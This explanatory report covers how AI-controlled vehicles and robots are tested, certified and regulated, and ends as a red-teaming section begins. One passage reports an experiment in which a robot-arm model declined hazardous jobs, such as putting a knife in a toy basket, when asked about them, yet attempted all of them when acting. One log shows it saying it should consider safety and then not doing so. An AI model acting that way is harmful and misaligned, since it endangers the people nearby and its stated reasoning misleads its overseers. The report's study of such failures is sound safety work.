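An authority approves a particular version of a vehicle's software, but the carmaker may replace that version within weeks. To deal with this, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates, with a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether the change affects anything that an authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which can extend the approval, ask for more tests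 or require a new approval. Otherwise, the manufacturer can install the update without asking the authority. An identification number links the software in the car to its approval.

The procedure works well when engineers know what they have changed. Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to stop earlier for school buses. In a modular system, engineers could change the rule for buses and test mainly that. If they retrain an end-to-end model on more recordings of buses, every parameter may change, and the car could become worse at passing cyclists. The manufacturer can't tell from the size or purpose of the update which claims in the safety case still hold. It has to repeat a large share of the tests, so it may be tempted to conclude that the update was minor.

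In October 2026, the Netherlands made a different suggestion to the UN's AI group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would have an "AI management system" covering training data, development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would regulate these processes and not need to re-approve each model update.

This would get safety fixes to drivers sooner, and an authority could hardly carry out a full assessment every two weeks. But an audit that finds a company's testing procedure to be good may not show whether the latest model passed by a comfortable margin. As a compromise, authorities could let a manufacturer install an update without new approval if the update passed an agreed set of scenarios, some of them unknown to the developers. The manufacturer would still need approval for updates that let the car drive faster or on new kinds of road.

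In September 2026 a UN working party adopted amendments to Regulation 156, which covers software identification and updates, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The European Commission has also proposed changes to Regulation 185 that would link problems found on the road to a review of the approval. The Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, because a single update can put the same fault into every car at once.

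## How robot makers measure what a learned model does

Carmakers can all count collisions per mile, though they disagree about what counts as a collision. Robots do too many different jobs for a single measure like that, so developers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finished its task. This is a reasonable guide to whether a robot is useful, but it gives little information about whether the robot is safe to stand next to.

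### What 50 trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts to put a mug on a shelf. Its observed success rate, *p*, is 0.8, and for *n* attempts the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

The true rate could therefore be from about 69% to 91%. If a rival robot succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts, the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points.

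Suppose also that the robot did nothing harmful in its 50 attempts. By the same reasoning used for test miles without a failure, the true rate of harmful events could still be 5.8%, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, a robot that did the job 500 times in a shift would cause 29 harmful events. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a harmful event. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of testing for one task and one version of the model.

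Success rates also don't measure harm, and running more attempts would not fix that. An attempt counts as a success even if the robot brushes a worker's face on its way to the right shelf. It counts as a failure if the robot stops because a worker is too close and then runs out of time.

### The Toyota Research Institute study

Toyota Research Institute, which helped Boston Dynamics train the Atlas model, has published one of the most careful tests of robot models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), its researchers tested whether training one model on many tasks makes it better at each of them.

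The researchers trained their models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, from more than 500 tasks of their own and from public robot data. They then compared the broadly trained model, the same model after fine-tuning (further training) on a single task, and a baseline trained from scratch on only that task. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table to coring an apple and installing a bicycle's brake rotor.

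The study includes 1,800 runs on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each model attempted each task 50 times on real robots, or about 200 times in simulation, under each set of conditions. Some runs used familiar conditions, while in others the researchers changed details such as the lighting or the positions of objects.

A tester who knows which model is new may unintentionally place the mug in a slightly easier position for it. To prevent this, the researchers ran the models in random order from each starting position and did not tell the tester which was which. The tester matched each scene to a reference image laid over the live camera view, then answered yes-or-no questions during the run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original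 judgment of success in 2.3% of the runs they rechecked.

To estimate each success rate, the researchers first treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated that with the results. With 40 successes in 50, this gives a range of plausible rates that averages 79%. To compare two models, they used a sequential form of Barnard's exact test, which goes through the paired results one at a time and stops once the difference is clear. They limited the risk of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%, divided among the three pairs of models. They did not adjust for the number of tasks, so a few of the differences on single tasks may be due to chance.

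On all tasks combined, the fine-tuned model beat the baseline, both in simulation and on real robots. Its advantage was larger when conditions changed. On the 16 simulated tasks from its broad training, it was clearly better on 3 in familiar conditions and on 10 in changed ones. This is encouraging for use in factories and homes, where conditions usually vary.

Broad training also reduced the need for new recordings. In simulation, the fine-tuned model matched the baseline on a new task with less than 30% as much data. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations (about 34) got further than a baseline trained on all of them.

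Without fine-tuning, the broad model was no better than the baseline overall, and it was worse on real robots in familiar conditions. The researchers later found that they had scaled its training data incorrectly, which may have hurt its performance.

These results are about training methods. The success rates are a poor guide to how a robot would do at work, because the researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success. They did this because a test that every model passes can't show which one is better. Each result also comes from one trained copy of a model, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

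The study did not measure safety. Its two measures were success and task completion, which is the share of a task's steps that the robot finished. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model never moved the robot from its starting position. Each of those attempts counts as a failure, as would one in which the robot threw the cup. A run in which the robot slices an apple counts as a success no matter how close the blade comes to someone's hand. The researchers list safety in changing surroundings among the unsolved problems of robot evaluation.

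In April 2026 the run-by-run results appeared on Dryad, a public archive for research data, as *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026). Outsiders can now check the success counts and redo the statistical analysis, which is rare in this field. But the files have no column for contact with people, excessive force or near misses.

### Testing inside a learned world model

A robot maker that retrains every few weeks can't run 1,800 real trials each time. Some developers therefore test robots inside a learned world model, the kind of network that Waymo uses to generate test drives. 1X has built one for its humanoids.

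The test starts from a real camera image. The world model predicts what the camera would see after each of the control model's movements, and the control model uses that prediction to choose its next movement, which makes the test closed-loop. A person or another model then judges from the generated video whether the robot succeeded.

Such a score is of little use until somebody runs the same control models on real robots and compares the results. The world model might rank five versions correctly, which would be enough to choose one for real trials, but still be badly wrong about how often each version drops the mug.

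Conventional simulators already have this problem. Google DeepMind tested how well its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, directs a separate model that moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells customer-service agents, reproduces the scores from DeepMind's charts. ER 2 scored 60.0% with a real robot and 42.9% in simulation, while its predecessor scored 48.6% and 37.4%. Simulation ranked the two planners correctly but showed only about half of the improvement seen with the real robot.

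The Toyota researchers found two tasks on which robots did better in reality than in simulation. One was turning a mug the right way up. When the researchers cut off the real runs at the simulator's time limit, the success rate fell to about the same low level as in simulation, so the limit probably caused the discrepancy. They have not explained the discrepancy on the other task, which involved kiwi fruit.

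An automatic judge adds errors of its own. According to Utomo, ER 2 judged success correctly in 82.4% of videos, the best result among the five models that DeepMind compared. If its errors were equally common in both directions, a robot with a true success rate *s* would get this score:

measured rate = 0.824 × s + 0.176 × (1 − s)

A robot that really succeeds 80% of the time would score 69%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would score 56%, so the 20-point difference would shrink to 13. Testers who know the judge's error rate can correct for this.

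They would have much more trouble with rare harm. If one run in 1,000 was harmful and the same judge wrongly flagged 17.6% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 176 false alarms for each harmful run. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the judge would miss more harmful runs.

Like learned driving simulators, the world model may generate rare events badly, and few recordings show a robot hurting someone. Lin, Arora and colleagues, most of them at Toyota Research Institute, say in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* that available robot data still cover too few situations for control models to generalise well. A world model trained on similar recordings would have the same gaps. Testing in it could be a good way to choose between versions of a plate-stacking model, but the results would be much weaker evidence that either version is safe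 around a child.

### Tests of judgement

Success rate measures whether a robot completes its task, so a robot that carries out a dangerous instruction perfectly scores 100%. Tests of judgement measure whether the robot refuses, stops or asks for help when it should. These tests can include dangerous instructions given by mistake, while red-teaming covers deliberate attacks.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (October 2026) reports a small experiment with a low-cost robot arm, consisting of 15 trials of hazardous jobs. One job was to put a knife in a toy basket, and the others involved chocolate that a cat might eat, and vitamins. The model controlling the arm attempted the job in every trial. It completed the job in four trials and failed in the other 11 because it handled the objects badly. When it gave up, its stated reason was the difficulty of the movement, never the danger.

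Before the arm first moved, the researchers also showed the model the same camera images and asked it about the instruction. It declined all 15 hazardous jobs and said who could get hurt, and it accepted all 15 harmless jobs in a control group. The model could evidently recognise the danger, but this had almost no effect on what it did once it was moving the arm. In one log, it noted that it should consider safety and dosage before proceeding, but it never considered either.

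A more capable arm would probably have done more harm in this experiment, because in 11 trials only the arm's clumsiness prevented harm. A robot maker that improved its robot's success rate without adding a safety check could therefore make the robot more dangerous.

The remedy looks simple, since the robot only has to put the question to its own model before it starts. The model gave the same answers from the text alone, so the test covered only hazards that anyone could spot from the wording. Refusing "put the pan on the hob" because a cloth is lying there would be harder, since the model would have to see the cloth. Asking only at the start also misses a person who walks in halfway through. The sample was small, and 15 refusals out of 15 are statistically compatible with a true refusal rate of only 80%.

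Other developers put a language model in charge of the whole task, so that it can turn down a request or stop the robot midway. Engineers call such a model an orchestrator. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), an outside benchmark, tests orchestrators on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The researchers gave four language models the same safety documents and tools for controlling the robot. A depth camera supplied data for the proximity rules, and a positioning system tracked whether the robot stayed inside its work area.

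The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open Qwen model. All are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the method is more useful than any ranking of them. The benchmark also doesn't test a model that Unitree trained, and a buyer who connects a different language model to the same G1 gets a robot with different judgement.

### Google DeepMind's safety benchmark

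Google DeepMind, a frontier lab that supplies models to robot makers, released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. It has a planner, ER 2, and a vision-language-action model that turns the planner's instructions into movement. A third model runs on the robot itself without an internet connection. In the announcement, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a safety benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that it tests in the planner:

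- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the movement model away from tasks that are impossible or unlike its training
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

The third and fourth are unusual and valuable because they give a robot credit for recognising what it can't do, whereas an ordinary success rate penalises it for stopping to ask. But as in the SimLingo safety case, refusals should count for little unless the planner also accepts harmless work.

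DeepMind put its ASIMOV-Agentic results in a separate technical report on safety. At launch, it published charts for two other tests, and Utomo gives the values.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity test (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

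ER 1.6, a model specialised for robots, came out in April 2026 and did far worse on both tests than the two general-purpose models. A robot maker that had chosen it for its specialised training would have got a planner that broke safety instructions more than half the time. ER 1.6's successor scored much higher, but 93.0% still means an error in about one case in 14. Some of those errors may be false alarms, which only waste time, but in the rest the model would have failed to notice a person.

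*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. The frame rate could be a problem in practice, because the streaming version accepts at most one camera frame a second, according to Utomo. Between two frames, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover more than the one-metre distance used in the test.

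Google DeepMind is fairly open about such limits. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier version 1.5, describes the model's stopping feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any use where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read literally, that would rule out most jobs in which a humanoid works among people. A company that wants to sell a robot for those jobs needs protective hardware that works even when the planner is wrong.

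The July figures predate DeepMind's newest model. Parada (2026) announced this successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November and said that it improves dexterity, reliability and safety.

### What the robot makers publish

DeepMind also published success rates for eleven tasks with Gemini Robotics 2. The robot picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. With a five-fingered hand, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. All five results for that hand are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If there were 25 attempts, the true rate for screwing in a bulb could be between about 17% and 55%.

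Utomo looked for equivalent figures from other developers in August 2026 and found none from Figure, Tesla or Unitree. Figure had released videos of its Helix 02 model at work, including four minutes with a dishwasher, but gave no success rates. Tesla had not named the model that controls its humanoid, Optimus. These findings are tentative, because Utomo was making a sales argument for detailed performance figures and the companies may have published some since.

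The detailed statistics for Boston Dynamics come from a study that its partner, Toyota Research Institute, ran on other robots. A dash in the table leaves open whether the company publishes anything.

| Company | Success rates by task | Tests of judgement or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (comparator) | Eleven tasks, from 32% to 92% | Two sets of scores at launch, plus ASIMOV-Agentic |
| Boston Dynamics | Describes a test suite for Atlas; its partner has published full results for other robots | – |
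| Figure | None found for Helix 02 (August 2026) | – |
| 1X | – | – |
| Agility Robotics | – | – |
| Tesla | None found for Optimus (August 2026) | – |
| Unitree | None found for its open model, UnifoLM-VLA-0 (August 2026) | Outside researchers have tested other companies' language models on its G1 |

The figures that do exist are hard to compare. A commenter who works on these models, quoted by Utomo, says that nearly every model now scores about 95% on popular benchmarks and that most companies have their own tests. A company can also raise its success rate by choosing easier tasks. The Toyota researchers chose harder ones, which lowered theirs.

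Publishing honest figures can also bring bad publicity. Online commenters cited DeepMind's 36% for the light bulb as evidence that its whole approach was failing, while a competitor that releases only a polished video gives them no figure to criticize. Customers who want better evidence may have to ask for it before they buy. For each task and software version, they need the number of attempts and successes, and a separate count of how often the robot touched a person, dropped something or had to be stopped. Toyota's testers already answer a list of questions about every real run, so adding a few questions about harm would take little extra work.

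## Safety controllers and machine standards around a learned model

Nobody has yet shown by testing alone that a robot controlled by a learned model is safe to stand next to. Manufacturers therefore usually leave the model unverified and add a separate safety controller, a small computer with fixed rules that can limit the robot's speed or force, or stop it. The rules are few and simple enough for an engineer to check every one. The model can output any movement, but the motors carry it out only within the controller's limits.

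### From a person entering to a stop

Suppose a robot arm with a learned control model packs boxes in a marked area, and a worker walks in to pick up a dropped glove.

1. A laser scanner near the floor detects the worker's legs at the boundary and switches off two separate signals. Both signals stay on while the area is clear, so a cut cable has the same effect as a person.
2. The safety controller reads the signals on two processors that check each other. If either signal goes off, or the processors disagree, it orders a stop.
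3. The motors brake the arm. The controller then cuts their power, and mechanical brakes hold the arm in place. Engineers call this a category 1 stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and a category 2 stop leaves it on while the robot stands still.
4. The arm stays still until the worker has left and somebody outside the area presses a reset button.

The learned model is not involved in this. It may keep sending commands, but the motors have no power and cannot carry them out.

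The boundary must be far enough away for the arm to stop before the worker gets there. Suppose the scanner and controller take 0.15 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes from 1 metre per second in 0.4 seconds. Engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so the two distances are:

worker: 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m

arm: 1.0 × 0.15 + ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.35 m

The boundary has to be at least 1.23 metres from the arm, plus a margin for measurement errors. The model on Boston Dynamics' Atlas generally runs only once every 0.8 seconds. If the stop had to wait that long for a model, the worker and the arm would move another 2.1 metres closer together, and the robot would need a much larger clear area around it.

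### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

A safety controller can fail too. Two standards grade the reliability of a safety function, which is a single protective task such as "stop when someone enters". ISO 13849, for machinery, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Both limit the rate of dangerous failures, which are faults that would keep the function from working when it is needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the levels correspond roughly as follows.

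| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

To find the performance level (PL) a safety function needs under ISO 13849, engineers ask whether an injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they would have a chance to avoid it. If a serious injury is possible and people are unlikely to avoid the hazard, the function needs PL d when exposure is rare and PL e when it is frequent.

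Engineers then calculate the level their design achieves, based on the expected life of each component, the share of dangerous faults that the system's self-checks detect, and whether a second channel can take over if one fails. They must also follow a controlled process for writing the software.

Testing could hardly establish such low rates directly. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show a rate below one in a million per hour, which is about 340 years for one robot. Engineers can instead calculate the rates for conventional hardware because they know how relays and processors wear out and can trace what each fault would do, but they have no comparable method for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

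The levels describe how reliable a function is, not whether it is adequate. A PL d speed limiter will very rarely let an arm exceed its limit, but somebody still has to decide whether the limit is low enough for the job.

### What ISO 10218 now requires

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. The 2011 edition required performance level d (PL d) for safety functions in general, and an architecture in which no single fault could disable them. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the committee for robot standards, the new edition largely replaces this blanket rule with a default level for each function.

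Protective stops and reduced speed, which may be no more than 250 millimetres per second, have a default of PL d or SIL 2. An emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. Engineers treat it as a backup because it works only if somebody sees the danger and reaches the button in time. A designer can depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots are a separate class, usually with PL b.

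The new edition also incorporates an older specification for robots that work near people without a fence. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps force and pressure below set limits. IBF Solutions explains that the standard treats a trapped hand differently from an arm that the robot pushes aside, because the trapped person can't move away.

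On 7 September 2026 the EU listed both parts of the standard as harmonised, so regulators presume that a robot built to them meets the legal requirements they cover. But the listing is under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. The standard will probably need a new listing for the presumption to apply after that.

### Falls, homes and boiling water

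The whole approach assumes that a stopped robot is a safe robot. That is true of an arm bolted to the floor, but a robot on two legs needs power to stay upright. If a controller cuts the power to a robot 1.7 metres tall and it topples like a rigid pole, the speed of its head when it reaches the floor is:

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

That speed is about 25 km/h, or 28 times the reduced-speed limit in ISO 10218. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land less hard, but the worker who triggered the stop may be standing beside it.

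A category 1 stop gives the robot time to kneel or sit before the power goes off, and a category 2 stop lets it stand still under power. Both rely on the software that keeps the robot balanced. If that software is a learned model, a safe stop depends on the model, even though the safety controller was supposed to work regardless of what the model did. Users currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*.

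A safety boundary is impractical in a home, because a robot that stopped whenever somebody came within 1.5 metres could hardly hand anyone a cup. Its maker would have to rely on force limits, and a limit suited to a factory worker may be far too high for a toddler. ISO 10218 offers little help in setting limits for the home, because its scope excludes places open to the public, people of all ages and consumer products, according to ISO's description of part 1.

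Force limits also don't account for what the robot is carrying. A robot can move slowly and gently enough to meet every limit in the standard and still scald a child with a cup of boiling water. The object's shape also affects pressure. A push of 50 newtons through a fingertip with an area of one square centimetre is fairly harmless, but the same push through a knife point of one square millimetre produces a hundred times the pressure. In a conventional installation, an engineer can assess the arm's tool beforehand, but a robot controlled by a general-purpose model may pick up objects that no one has assessed.

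A maker could forbid hot liquids and knives, but the robot would need its learned model to recognise them. The low-cost arm tried to put a knife in a toy basket after its own model had labelled the job dangerous, which suggests that makers can't yet rely on the model to enforce such a rule.

### The successive designs of Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company worked through some of these problems with Digit, its warehouse humanoid. The company is writing about its own product, but it is unusually frank about what earlier versions lacked.

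| Design | Protection | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Third generation | A remote emergency stop | Somebody had to notice the danger and press it |
| Next step | A safety controller outside the robot | Digit fell over when communication failed |
| Later version | A safety controller on board, a category 1 stop and a control pendant for the customer's staff | Agility still keeps Digit behind barriers |
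| Fifth generation, as planned in 2026 | Onboard detection of people, with no barriers | The detection relies on AI |

The external controller was a safety measure that added a hazard. Engineers normally want a lost signal to cause a stop, as with the cut cable to the laser scanner, but a lost signal made Digit fall. Agility therefore moved the controller on board and let the robot come to a controlled stop before the power goes off.

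Even then, Agility judged that this was "not enough to guarantee the safety of people" around Digit. Each robot in the field works in a workcell, an area with physical barriers that separate it from employees when its movement or balance could endanger them. The barriers protect people whatever the control model does, but they also remove much of the reason for giving a robot a human shape, which is to let it work in places built for people.

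The fifth generation of Digit is supposed to share a space with people and keep a safe distance from them, which Agility calls "cooperative safety". This is speed and separation monitoring for a walking robot. The protected zone has to move with the robot, so a scanner fixed to the floor can't monitor it. Agility plans to detect people with AI running on an Nvidia computer inside the robot.

Agility expects robots to reach shops, hospitals and homes later, and says that using them there will require much stronger evidence. It also argues that companies whose demonstration robots bump into people have not prioritised safety. Agility competes with those companies, but its criticism is somewhat more credible because it has been slow to move its own robots out of the workcell.

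### A standard for robots that must balance

Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. According to ISO, it was a committee draft in June 2026, meaning national standards bodies were still commenting on it. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. At that pace the standard would arrive around the middle of 2028, well after humanoids entered factories. A later part will cover installing such robots for particular jobs.

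The draft covers falls, but it applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, not to homes. It also excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid, so it leaves out the cup of boiling water. For household robots, ISO points to other standards, including ISO 13482. A separate project, ISO 25874, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots for users of any age, but ISO (2026) still listed it as a working draft in January.

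### Nvidia's Halos for Robotics

The computer that Agility plans to use is part of Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware, software and inspection services that Nvidia (2026) launched on 22 June 2026. Agility was the first robot maker to adopt it. The description below comes mostly from Nvidia, and the product was available only in early access at launch.

Nvidia distinguishes "inside-out" safety, which uses sensors on the robot, from "outside-in" safety, which uses cameras around the building. Its main outside-in example is a driverless forklift that loads a trailer. The forklift's own sensors often mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The system described by Nvidia works like this:

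1. Cameras cover the loading area, and a neural network tracks every person and vehicle in the pictures.
2. A monitor looks for conditions that make the network unreliable, such as a blocked camera, a lost connection or a failed light.
3. Another program combines reports from several cameras, drops those below a confidence threshold and discards any that arrive late.
4. A set of fixed rules runs on a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power and clock. If the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the rules switch off the forklift's onboard protection so that it can work at full speed.
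5. When a worker enters, or the monitor raises an alarm, the rules switch the protection back on.

The fixed rules resemble a conventional safety controller, and Nvidia says the island is capable of SIL 3. But that rating applies to the island's hardware. If the network misses a worker, the island will leave the forklift's protection off even when its hardware is working correctly.

Suppose workers enter the loading area 20 times in an eight-hour shift while the forklift is in the trailer, and the network misses one entry in 10,000. That is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ missed people per hour, 250 times the upper limit for SIL 2. To reach that limit, the network could miss only one entry in 2.5 million. The comparison is loose, because an integrity level concerns faults in the system and not every missed person is hurt, but it shows how much better a detector has to be when another protection depends on it.

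The monitor would catch some of these misses, such as when steam covers a lens, but it may not catch one where a worker crouches behind a pallet in good light. Discarding late reports is also risky if one of them concerns a person who has just walked in, so the system has to treat missing reports as a danger. Nvidia's monitor is meant to do this when a connection drops.

An outside-in system that could only add stops would raise fewer doubts, because the forklift's own sensors would still be working if the system's cameras missed someone. Switching those sensors off makes the forklift faster, but it also makes a neural network part of the safety function.

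At launch, TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had inspected the trailer-loading concept but was still inspecting whether the computer and software were ready for certification. Robot makers can also bring their designs to Nvidia's inspection lab, where Nvidia's experts check whether they have integrated Nvidia's products correctly. The lab has outside accreditation, and a separate certification body makes the final decision. Nvidia still has a commercial interest in the result, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) compares the certificate to an "Intel Inside" sticker.

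Nvidia's *Robotics Safety* calls the Halos operating system "safety-certified" but tells readers to check the current documents for the configuration and scope of each hardware certificate. A robot maker would need to check these before relying on the label.

### Standards for AI inside a safety function

Halos and the next Digit both depart from the original arrangement, in which the learned model stays outside the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function from AI outside it, and divides the second group by whether the AI can still affect the safety function indirectly.

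A network that detects people so that a robot can stop is part of the safety function. A box-packing model on a robot protected by a laser scanner is outside the safety function, but it could still affect safety indirectly. If it kept swinging the arm towards the boundary, it would trigger more stops, and the protection could fail at any of them. The report also covers whether existing functional-safety methods can handle the particular AI technique. For a large neural network, these methods are mostly not enough on their own, so the maker needs additional measures.

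The technical report gives guidance and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set them. In June 2026 Nvidia still described it as upcoming. Agility, which contributes to it, wants makers to measure how often their AI fails and whether the system detects the failure, and to keep checking after sale in case conditions change. Nvidia says it convenes the work on both this specification and IEC 61508. That would mean a supplier is leading work on the rules by which others will judge its product, although companies with the relevant expertise often write standards.

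### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

Whether AI is part of the safety function will soon have legal consequences in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* notes that the Digital Omnibus, which took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, did not change that date.

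Makers of most machines can assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that makers of products in six categories must go to an outside body. Four categories cover traditional hazards such as vehicle lifts. The other two concern machine learning that performs a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". One covers safety components of this kind, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. For a built-in system, the outside body examines only that system, so its approval does not cover the rest of the machine.

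The maker can submit a design for examination, have its whole quality system assessed or have each machine checked. It must do one of these even if it follows a harmonised standard.

The regulation also requires makers, when assessing a machine's risks, to consider how self-evolving behaviour could foreseeably change over the machine's life. A control system with such behaviour and some degree of autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year in case an authority asks for it.

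These requirements suit a robot that stacks crates in one corner of a warehouse. A household humanoid that takes spoken instructions has no obvious "defined task", and its maker could define the task so broadly that the limit would barely restrict the robot.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that learned during training and then stayed fixed. Most AI in machines is fixed after training.

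The choice between the narrow and broad readings determines how the law treats the most likely designs. The narrow reading is closer to the wording, because a frozen network does not evolve. But the broad reading better serves the purpose, since an outside check is useful mainly because nobody can verify a learned detector by reading its rules, and freezing the network doesn't change that.

| Design | Does a learned system ensure a safety function? | Compulsory outside assessment? |
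|---|---|---|
| Learned control model behind a fixed-rule controller | No | Not on this ground |
| Frozen network that detects people and triggers stops | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |
| The same network, if it keeps learning after sale | Yes | Yes |

The rule covers a machine only if its learned system ensures a safety function, so SiliconANGLE goes too far in suggesting that the rule could cover any machine that runs on a foundation model. A robot maker can therefore avoid the outside assessment by keeping AI out of its safety functions, which is probably a good incentive while the standards are unfinished.

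Makers that do go to an outside body in 2027 will find few settled criteria. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standard under the regulation covers AI yet, and the AI requirements the Commission must add do not have to apply until August 2028.

### Figure's safety centre and the lawsuit

Figure, the maker of the Helix model, promised in January 2025 to do more than any of these rules required. Its safety chief, Robert Gruendel, announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety. According to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*, the centre would test whether the robots stayed stable when still and moving, recognised people and animals, and moved so as to avoid injuries. Figure also promised quarterly reports that would list failures. It is unclear whether it ever published that list.

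Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. On 21 November he sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel alleges that the company had no formal safety procedures or risk assessments for its robots when he arrived in late 2024. He says management at first approved a safety plan but later weakened a version it had shown to investors.

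In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. According to the complaint, the force was twenty times the threshold of pain and more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee.

In a simple springy collision, the peak force is proportional to speed. If the impact figures are accurate, meeting a force limit set at the pain threshold would mean cutting the peak force to a twentieth. Figure would have to slow the arm to a twentieth of its test speed, or make it lighter or softer. An arm that moved at 5 metres per second, for example, would have to slow to 0.25 metres per second, which is the reduced-speed limit in ISO 10218.

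Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped a project to certify the emergency stop and removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post based on the complaint. He says that employees stood close to the robots without the necessary barriers. Agility says it put Digit behind barriers even after fitting an onboard safety controller.

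Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel "for poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court. According to the complaint, the company told him at the time that it was firing him because of a change in business direction, and a few weeks earlier it had praised his work and raised his pay by $10,000. These details help his claim of retaliation but don't establish that the robots were as dangerous as he says.

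The main legal question is why Figure dismissed Gruendel. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that California law presumes retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Gruendel is seeking lost pay and punitive damages.

No court appears to have ruled on the allegations, so they remain unproven. A court could also decide the employment claim without settling whether Figure's robots had adequate protection. Figure could answer much of that question by publishing its impact measurements, the certification status of its emergency stop and the failures it promised to list.

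## Red-teaming of vehicles, robots and in-car assistants

The tests and safety controllers described so far mostly guard against accidents and faults. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system behave unsafely so that its maker can fix the weakness. In industry, the term covers three different practices, and a firm that does one may never have tried the others.

| Practice | Who does it | What it yields | Does a rule require it? |
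|---|---|---|---|
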